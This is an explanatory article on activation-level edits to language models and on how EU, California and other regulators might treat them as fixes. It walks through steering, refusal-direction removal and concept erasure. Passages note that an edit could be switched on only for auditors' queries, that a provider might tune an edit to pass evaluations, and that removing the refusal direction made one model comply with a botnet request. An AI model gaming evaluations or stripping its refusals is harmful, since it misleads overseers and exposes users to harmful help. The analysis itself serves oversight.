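# Should regulators accept activation-level edits as evidence that a model's behavior is fixed?

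## What an activation-level edit is

An activation-level edit is a deliberate change to the numbers that an AI model computes while it processes an input. Developers make such edits to change how a model behaves without retraining it. The technique comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work internally, and most of the work concerns large language models. It matters for regulation because a provider ordered to correct a model may offer an edit as the correction.

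Suppose a company sells a language model that reads a résumé and a job description and answers whether the applicant should get an interview. An auditor submits pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and finds that the model recommends applicants of one race more often than equally qualified applicants of another. Retraining the model would take time and money, so the company proposes to find the pattern of internal numbers that tracks race and hold it at a neutral value whenever the model handles an application. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, built such an edit for four open models, and in their tests it kept the gap in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points. Whether a regulator should accept the edit as a fix depends in part on what it changes in the model.

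### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token. Activations differ from one résumé to the next, while the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same.

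A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it, and for that reason, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call the running sequence of vectors the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer ℓ in one line:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

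After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that all the components share. A number added at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, so a change at one point in the stream can affect everything after it.

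Streams in real models are wide. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a width of 2,880 numbers for both models. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and a width of 3,584.

### How developers find a direction

Many edits rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that models represent concepts approximately as directions in activation space. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, note that many concepts fit the hypothesis, with exceptions such as the days of the week, which models represent in a circle. The usual way to find a concept's direction, called the difference of means, is to take two groups of inputs that differ in the concept, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other.

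Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two résumés with names typical of group A produce the activations (5, 6) and (7, 8), and two with names typical of group B produce (2, 2) and (4, 4). The group means are (6, 7) and (3, 3), and the difference between them is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8).

The component of an activation h along d is the dot product d·h, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It measures how strongly h points along d. For the group A résumé at (7, 8), the component is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.6. For the group B résumé at (2, 2), it is 2.8. The two group means have components of 9.2 and 4.2.

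The choice of examples matters because the subtraction picks up whatever differs between the groups on average. If most of the group A résumés also came from one city, the direction would mix race with geography. Researchers choose examples in different ways. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a usable vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Karvonen and Marks used a synthetic set of decision scenarios, averaged over all token positions, and computed separate directions for race and gender at every layer. They also divided each entry of the difference by its standard deviation, so that entries with a naturally large spread would not dominate, and then scaled the result to length one.

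### Adding, projecting out and shifting

With a direction in hand, a developer can do several things to an activation. Addition is the simplest:

h′ = h + cv

Here v is the steering vector and c is its strength, which is negative if the aim is to weaken a behavior. Turner and colleagues introduced the method as Activation Addition. In one test, they built a vector from prompts about weddings and added it to the activations of GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. When they added it at the most effective layer, more than 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without the vector.

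Projection removes the component along d altogether:

h′ = h − d(d·h)

Affine concept editing, the method in the screening case, moves the component to a chosen neutral value b:

h′ = h − (d·h − b)d

Karvonen and Marks set b at the midpoint between the two group means. In the example, the means are 4.2 and 9.2, so b is 6.7. The table shows each operation applied to one résumé from each group.

| Operation | Group A résumé | Component along d | Group B résumé | Component along d |
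|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 8) | 10.6 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Subtract the difference (3, 4) | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (−1, −2) | −2.2 |
| Project d out | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0 |
| Shift to the midpoint | (4.66, 4.88) | 6.7 | (4.34, 5.12) | 6.7 |

Subtraction moves both résumés by the same amount, so the gap between them remains 7.8. An offset can push a model toward or away from a behavior in general, but it does not by itself make two applicants look alike. Projection and shifting both close the gap along d but leave every other difference between the résumés in the vector. This is desirable when the remaining difference is work experience, but a problem when it is another trace of race that d does not capture.

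Projecting and shifting leave the activation in different places. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argued in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that projection assumes without justification that zero means "the concept is absent". In the example, neither group has a component near zero, so projection moves every résumé's activation to a place where no ordinary résumé's would be. Marshall and colleagues showed that this can matter in practice by editing refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, projecting out the refusal direction produced nonsense, while an affine edit along the same direction produced coherent text.

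Marshall and colleagues' formula also uses a number, α, to control the behavior. They first set the component to its average on examples without the behavior, then add α times the difference of means. Setting α to 0 should then switch the behavior off, and setting it to 1 should switch it on, whatever the prompt. Simple addition doesn't give this control, because the result depends on how strongly the prompt has already triggered the behavior. When they used addition on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model refused a request to build a botnet at both settings, because adding with α = 0 changes nothing. With the affine edit, it complied at 0 and refused at 1. The control was imperfect, since values slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best.

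None of these formulas fully specifies an edit. Marshall and colleagues changed every token at a single layer near the middle of the network, and found that a poor choice of layer either had no effect or produced nonsense. Karvonen and Marks changed every token at every layer. Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some token positions. A provider that tells a regulator only that it has "removed the race direction" has left out most of what another engineer would need to reproduce the work.

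### Directions from sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks

Besides taking a difference of means, researchers can find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving a sizable part unexplained. A developer can turn a feature up or down like any other direction. For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of the model in which Anthropic had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.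 When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

In a concept-bottleneck model, the labeled directions are part of the design. The network first estimates how strongly each concept on a human-readable list is present, then computes its output from those estimates. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a model of this type with more than 33,000 concepts, and proposed correcting its behavior by changing concept values instead of retraining. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes the interface for these edits, in which an operator replaces the model's estimate for a concept with a chosen value. No fixed list covers everything in a text, so generative models of this type tend to have an unlabeled channel beside the labeled one, which could in principle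 carry information about an applicant's race.

### Where the edit lives and who can switch it off

A developer can apply any of these operations at run time with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the activation, changes it and passes it on. This leaves the weights unchanged. A developer can also build projection into the weights themselves.

The reason is short enough to give in full. Let z be the vector just before the last matrix W of an attention or feed-forward part, so that this part adds Wz to the residual stream. Write dᵀ for d laid out as a row, so that dᵀWz is the dot product of d with the update. Projecting d out of the update gives

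Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The expression in brackets does not depend on the input, so a developer can compute W′ = W − ddᵀW once, save it in place of W, and run the model without a hook. In the example, suppose W has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 3), and z is (1, 2). Then Wz is (7, 8), the activation of the group A résumé. The edited matrix W′ has the rows (−0.32, 0.48) and (0.24, −0.36), and W′z is (0.64, −0.48), the same result projection gave in the table.

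For the result to hold across the whole stream, the developer has to edit every matrix whose output feeds the stream, because any unedited matrix can bring the direction back. Glass and colleagues list the token embedding and, in each layer, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down-projection. Any bias terms that feed the stream need the same projection. Adding a scaling factor in front of ddᵀW weakens the direction instead of removing it. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction, although this cannot produce a concept that was not already there.

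A constant offset cannot be folded into W in the same way, because Wz varies with the input and the offset does not. It needs either a hook or an extra bias term, a fixed vector that the model adds at a given layer. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used bias terms in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They trained one vector for the end of each layer and froze all the original weights.

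An affine edit combines the two cases because it applies a projection and then adds a constant, b times d. If the developer uses one direction and one neutral value throughout the model, they can build the projection into the matrices and the constant into a bias term. Karvonen and Marks used a different direction at each layer and ran their edit at inference time.

For a regulator, the practical difference is who controls the edit. A run-time edit belongs to the serving software, the program that loads the model and answers requests. The standard package of vLLM, a popular program of this kind, does not let operators modify a model's internal states, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026). *vLLM Hook v1* presents a plug-in that adds this ability and takes its instructions from a configuration file, so whoever controls that file controls the edit. Another plug-in, the *vLLM plugin for interacting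 with activations during inference*, accepts steering vectors with each request, so an edit could be active for an auditor's queries and inactive for a customer's, with no change to the model file. If the weights are public, anyone who downloads them and runs them on other software gets the model without the edit.

An embedded edit is in every copy of the file, and no setting turns it off. It can still be reversed, because the provider will usually have kept the original weights and can restore them, and anyone with the file can train the model further. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time edits over embedded ones wherever hooks are available, because a developer can recompute the direction after the model has changed.

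### How edits compare with other remedies

Karvonen and Marks distinguish telling a model to disregard race, as a prompt does, from trying to remove its ability to use race. Anthropic similarly distinguished its bridge demonstration from adding an instruction or training on new data. The table compares edits with the other remedies a provider might propose.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it sits | Who can undo it |
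|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that the model receives | Instructions sent with each request | Anyone who can edit the instructions |
| Output filter | What reaches the user after the model has answered | Separate software | The operator of that software |
| Run-time edit | Activations; the weights stay the same | Serving software and its settings | The server's operator, or anyone running the weights elsewhere |
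| Embedded edit | Selected weights, by a stated formula | The model file | Anyone with the original file or the means to train further |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights, through training on new examples | The model file | As for an embedded edit |
| Retraining | All weights, from the start | A new model file | The provider, by returning to the old model |

An embedded edit and fine-tuning both produce a new model file. In fine-tuning, the developer chooses the examples and an optimization procedure determines the changes to the weights, which usually nobody can interpret. An embedded edit comes with a formula, so a second party can check the weights against it. That is an advantage, but it gives a regulator only part of the information they need.

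### Three claims a provider may be making

When the screening company reports that it has fixed its model, it may mean only that the edit is there, which is a claim of edit presence. For an embedded edit, an inspector can check this claim without any résumés by multiplying dᵀ by the edited matrix and looking for zeros. In the example, the first column gives 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0, and the second column also gives 0. For a run-time edit, the inspector has to examine the serving system instead and establish that the same configuration handles live traffic.

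The company may also mean that the model now treats applicants alike. This is a claim about behavioral effect, the measured change in what the model does on stated inputs. The evidence for it is a count of the model's decisions on paired résumés submitted before and after the edit. Edit presence is not enough to show this, because the model may still infer race from a part of the activation that the edit did not change. The company also needs to state which inputs it tested, because a result for information-technology résumés and short prompts may not hold for nursing applications, or when a customer adds three pages about company culture to the prompt.

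Finally, the company may mean that the fix is persistent, so the problem will not come back after later changes such as fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues report a clear case where a behavior came back although the edit remained in place. They edited the weights of five open models to suppress refusal, and the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90 percent to 6 percent. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The refusal rate rose to 61 percent, but by their measure the training restored only about 1 percent of the refusal direction's original strength in the weights. An inspector who checked only the weights would have found the edit almost intact, even though the models were again refusing most of the harmful prompts.

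## What the law can demand when a model must be corrected

Whether a model in that state counts as corrected depends on its provider's legal duty. The most detailed law on the subject, the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no rule about activation-level edits. Its provisions on correction use general terms such as "measures", "mitigation" and "conformity", so a regulator has to work out from these whether the provider must change the model or change what the model does.

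The Act treats models and products separately. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. National authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit assessment. The résumé-screening tool is a high-risk system, while the language model inside it may be a general-purpose model from another company. If one company or group makes both, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, places the product under the AI Office too, except in some sectors with their own supervisors.

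The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved several deadlines. National Law Review reported that it delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, by 16 months. The law firm CMS gives a later date for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

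| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images | From 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

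### Corrective action for high-risk systems

Article 20 of the Act is the central provision for a hiring tool. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider can choose the method, but an edit satisfies the article only if the whole system then meets the requirements. Until December 2027, however, an authority that finds bias in the screening tool has to rely on other law, such as the EU's long-standing ban on racial discrimination in employment.

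A developer may want data that records people's race to find a race direction or to check whether a model treats groups alike, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to companies that deploy those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but only where the processing is strictly necessary. Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from synthetic examples, so a provider using their method might struggle to show that it needed real applicants' data to build the edit. It could have a better case for using such data to test whether the edit works on real applications.

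### What the Commission can require of a model provider

Under Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Systemic risks are those that arise from the most capable models and could cause harm across the EU, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

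Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider take steps to comply with its duties, put mitigation measures in place, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, so a single poor test result would probably not be enough. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101.

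Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is the most likely way for an activation-level edit to enter EU enforcement, and much would then depend on the commitment's wording. Suppose a model has helped testers plan a biological attack, and its provider proposes an edit that strengthens refusal. A commitment to keep the edit in every deployed copy would cover only edit presence. To cover behavioral effect and persistence as well, the provider could commit to keeping harmful answers below a stated rate, on stated tests and after stated kinds of fine-tuning.

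The difference also matters if the fix fails. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. Under Article 6(2), the Commission can reopen a closed case when measures it requested "are ineffective" or when a provider has not respected its binding commitments. The test for commitments is whether the provider kept them, not whether they worked. If a provider committed only to installing the edit, it could keep that commitment while the harmful behavior came back, as refusal did in Glass and colleagues' models.

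The Commission could still reopen a case under Article 6(2) if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the systemic risks have changed significantly. The word "including" before the list suggests that further grounds are possible. A provider could contest any of these grounds. The regulation also leaves room for argument by wrongly citing Article 93(3) as the source of both requested measures and commitments. Article 93(3) covers only commitments, and the power to request measures is in Article 93(1). A commitment that states the required behavior would avoid most of these disputes.

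### What examiners may look at

The implementing regulation, in force since August 2026, is unusually specific about access. A Commission decision requesting access must name the technical means, components and conditions, and it can set minimum standards for speed and throughput so that a slow connection does not cripple the evaluation. Article 2(2) lists what the access may include:

- application programming interfaces, the channels through which software sends queries to a model
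- internal access, up to and beyond the levels the provider gives its own employees
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"

The last item nearly describes activation-level work. An examiner who can modify the system's state while it runs could switch an edit off, or replace its direction with a random one, and see what changes. The examiner can confirm that an edit is built into the weights with access to the weights alone, but needs access to the hosting infrastructure to confirm an edit applied at run time. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging that would track the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the provider to study the evaluation and tune an edit to pass it.

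This access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and it applies only to general-purpose models. A national authority investigating the screening tool could not use the regulation to inspect the tool's activations. When the Commission judges whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Researchers who know how to test activation-level edits often work with AI companies, so this rule could leave fewer candidates.

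The burden of proof depends on the stage of the case. To fine a provider, the Commission has to establish an infringement. It first sends preliminary findings, and the provider then has at least 21 days to reply with its own evidence. Article 7 requires that evidence to be correct, complete and not misleading. A provider that reported a successful edit but left out its own test showing that the behavior returned after fine-tuning would have trouble meeting that standard. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if it is continuing, so an edit that fails in its second year can still lead to a fine.

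### What the Code of Practice expects of a mitigation

The AI Act leaves most of the detail about mitigations to a code of practice that independent experts drafted for providers of general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the part on safety and security. That part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models with systemic risk and assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will be subject to it.

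Measure 5.1 of the chapter requires mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack is further training meant to remove a safeguard, while jailbreaking gets around one with a cleverly written prompt. The provider must also consider its release strategy. An edit that works well behind a company's own interface may be inadequate for a model whose weights anyone can download.

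The chapter gives examples of techniques, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting who has access. Activation-level edits are not listed, but they could still qualify because the list covers changes to model behavior in general and allows for "other emerging safety mitigations". It also includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". A provider might argue that concept erasure belongs in that category because it comes with a mathematical proof. But the category requires guarantees about behavior, and the proof so far covers only what a classifier can read from activations.

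Appendix 3.3 is the closest thing in EU rules to a test for an edit. When a provider's case for releasing a model depends on a mitigation, the provider has to evaluate how far the mitigation works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. For an edit, this means measuring its effect on behavior, checking that nobody can turn it off, and testing whether the effect lasts. Evaluators should have access to activations where appropriate, and to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, so they can compare behavior with and without the edit.

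The provider must do this work and report it. Its Model Report to the AI Office must describe every safety mitigation, explain how each one meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that letting providers set their own acceptable level of risk is a weakness. However, providers must define that level in advance, so they cannot easily relax it after seeing disappointing results from an edit.

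The chapter's definition of a "resolved" serious incident is looser. The provider must have adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, but the definition sets no level of performance that the corrected model must reach. A provider could read this as permission to close an incident when it switches on an edit, though the reference to assessing the risks makes that reading hard to defend.

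### A ban that depends on outputs

The EU's newest prohibition is a clearer example of a rule about behavior. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The latter are often called nudification apps. Legislators added the ban after users of xAI's Grok made and shared sexualized images of women and girls on a large scale. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026).

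The operative text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers any system that "generates or manipulates" such images. Under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, a provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and correct the problem where necessary. The ban does not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, so a company does not have to erase the concept of nudity from its model if its other safeguards work.

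Recital 12 lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. As in the Code, the list is open and does not mention activation-level edits. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned images. The word "demonstrably" matters most for an edit, because an engineer can show that a direction is missing from a model's weights without showing the effect on the images that the recital requires.

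The standard for tampering is narrower than the Code's. Providers must account for foreseeable ways to get around a safeguard without "significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model until an embedded edit stops working would probably count as a significant modification. A run-time edit on a model with public weights is harder to defend, since a user can avoid it without modifying anything. A provider that learns of such circumvention must still take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model.

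Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding on their own, and nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will read this one. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

### California and two older regimes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts developers of the most advanced models to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the means to verify the developers' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

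SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 93, so California cannot use it to order a developer to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model. It does prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would risk violating this prohibition if it told the public it had removed a model's ability to help with biological weapons when it had only confirmed that a steering vector was running. The screening company would not face this legal risk, because biased hiring is outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

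Regulators of medical devices and cars have dealt with software fixes for longer than AI regulators have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the maker of an AI-enabled device to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, the results required to pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the changes pass the tests. An AI regulator could treat edits the same way. The screening company might get advance permission to adjust its race direction whenever monitoring reveals a gap, on condition that each new version passes an agreed test before the company uses it on applicants.

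Confirming that a fix has been installed does not show that it works, as a Tesla recall illustrates. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in the United States because the controls in its Autopilot driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update and could confirm which cars had received it. But in April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes involving updated cars and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. A run-time edit to a model with an on-off setting could likewise be left off or reversed.

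### Three policies a regulator could adopt

The EU texts give a regulator little basis for refusing to consider activation-level edits at all, because their lists of techniques are open-ended and their standards concern results. Under the Code, alternative methods deserve recognition if providers can show equal or better safety outcomes. A blanket refusal would be simple to administer and would spare the agency from judging a technique its staff may not understand. Supporters could also cite Glass and colleagues' results as a reason for caution. But refusal would be hard to justify while the same regulator accepted fine-tuning, which is usually harder to inspect. The regulator would have a better basis for rejecting particular edits, such as a run-time edit for a model with public weights.

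At the other extreme, a regulator could accept the edit itself as proof. Checking an embedded edit avoids disputes over which test questions were fair, and a provider knows in advance what it has to do. The policy could work for a binding commitment that promises only to install the edit, but it fits poorly with almost every other requirement. Article 6(2) refers to ineffective measures, Appendix 3.3 covers whether a mitigation works and might stop working, and the nudification ban depends on what a system generates. Under this policy, the screening company could close its case with a column of zeros while its tool still favored one group of applicants.

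The remaining option, and the closest match to the existing rules, is to accept an edit as a mitigation but require the provider to prove its effect through behavior. The provider would still have to prove that the edit is in place, because test results mean little if customers receive a different configuration. It would also have to measure behavior before and after the edit, on inputs like those the product handles in use, and show what happens after the kinds of fine-tuning it expects. Behavioral tests can miss cases, but the main objection is cost, since a small company may find a thorough evaluation almost as expensive as retraining. The Code partly addresses this through proportionality, because the depth of testing depends on how much the safety case relies on the mitigation.

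Speed is the best argument for allowing edits in some role. Retraining can take a long time, and people may be harmed in the meantime. In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. These measures can even keep a model off the market. An edit might reduce the harm sooner than retraining and disrupt users less than losing the model.

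Under the Code, if a deliberate change to a model undermines the existing case for its safety, the provider must complete a full risk assessment and update its Model Report before releasing the changed version. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks, even if an engineer can compute the edit quickly. A regulator that needs to act sooner could restrict the model immediately and allow it back with the edit after a first round of behavioral tests.

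If a regulator accepts an activation edit as a temporary fix, it needs to set an end date, because a provider whose edit appears to work has less reason to pay for retraining. A binding commitment could set a deadline for the retrained model and require regular tests of the edited one until then. The retrained model would need its own tests. The provider could not rely on the old edit as a backup, because the retrained model's activations may represent race or refusal along a different direction.

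## What the mathematics of concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure changes a model's activations so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute, such as race, from them. Unlike most activation-level edits, which are supported only by test results, it comes with a mathematical proof. The proof is exact, but it covers only one kind of classifier and one set of activations.

Researchers understand the linear case best. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total. A probe is a classifier trained to read an attribute from activations.

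### From repeated projection to equal means

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict an attribute, then projected every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted total is zero. That classifier could no longer predict the attribute, but a new one often could by using another direction, so they repeated the procedure. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent at telling male-associated from female-associated words. A small neural network still reached 85.0 percent on the same edited vectors.

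Each round of projection also removes any other information along the deleted direction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out the difference between the group means once, which hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds had.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows why one step can be enough. In the paper, an attribute is linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it with a lower average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, than a constant guess that is the same for every input. The paper proves that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when all the groups have the same mean activation. The loss must be convex, meaning that the average penalty for two predictions is never lower than the penalty for their average. The loss functions that developers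 normally use to train classifiers are convex.

The proof starts with group A, where a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if every member received the group's average score. Because the classifier is linear, that average is the score of the group's mean activation. The same is true of group B. If the two means coincide, both groups have the same average score, so the classifier can do no better than one that gives everyone that score. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier whose score rises slightly in the direction from one mean to the other beats the best constant guess.

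Many edits satisfy the theorem. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean of the activations. W rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part of the rescaled activations that correlates with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, the formula removes a single direction.

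The midpoint shift from the first section also satisfies the theorem, because it moves both group means in that example to (4.5, 5). Karvonen and Marks's actual edit generally does not, because rescaling by standard deviations turns the direction away from the difference of means. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, removing the rescaled direction would leave the example's group means differing by (−0.92, 1.38). Their edit may still work, but the evidence has to come from tests.

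### Equal means with different spread

Suppose that after an edit, one number in the activation takes these values for four résumés:

| Group | Value | Value squared | Interview if the value is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | No |
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | −3 | 9 | No |
| B | 3 | 9 | Yes |

Both groups have a mean of zero, so the attribute is linearly guarded. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, would predict a 50 percent chance of group B for every résumé. A quadratic probe, which squares the value first, separates the groups perfectly with any cutoff between 1 and 9.

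As the last column shows, a tool that selects everyone scoring above 2 for an interview would select half of group B and nobody from group A, even though its score is linear and the means are equal. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about average loss, because selection depends on whether a score is above the cutoff.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves a bound that does cover yes-or-no decisions, but it requires a stronger condition. If the groups are the same size and no linear classifier's accuracy beats guessing by more than a certain margin, the groups' interview rates under any linear yes-or-no rule can differ by at most twice that margin. In the table, the cutoff at 2 sorts three of the four résumés correctly, which is 25 points better than guessing, and the interview rates differ by 50 points. A provider using this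 bound must report accuracy as well as loss.

Models may rarely encode a concept in spread alone. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes given only an activation's length performed near chance across seven language models and four concept datasets. However, length is only one of many nonlinear features.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the vectors that four image models computed from photos of celebrities, then tested whether probes could still detect the erased attribute. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. On new photos, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the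 image model. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 on those photos, so most of the information was still there.

The theorem guarantees a score of 0.5 on the fitting data, whatever the photos contain. A provider that reports such a score has shown that it did the arithmetic correctly, which is evidence that the edit is present but of little else.

### New data, other layers and other tokens

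LEACE equalizes the means of the examples used to fit it. A new sample has slightly different means, which explains why linear probes did a little better than chance on the new photos. He and colleagues show that, when the original signal is strong, the square of the leftover difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples, so a few thousand résumés is a small sample for a model whose activations have 3,584 dimensions.

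That result assumes the new data come from the same source. On résumés for a different kind of job, the group means may differ along a direction the edit did not change.

The guarantee also applies only at the point in the network where the developer makes the edit. Feed-forward layers contain nonlinear steps, and a common one replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying this step to the table above turns group A's values into 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, and group B's into 0 and 3, with a mean of 1.5. The means differ again, so a linear probe placed after this step could predict the group.

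Edits that a developer fits separately on the original model may fail when they run together, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE one layer at a time and fits each edit on activations that already include the earlier edits. Similarly, if an edit covers only the last token, attention can bring in information about the applicant's name from an earlier token.

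### Proxies and equally qualified applicants

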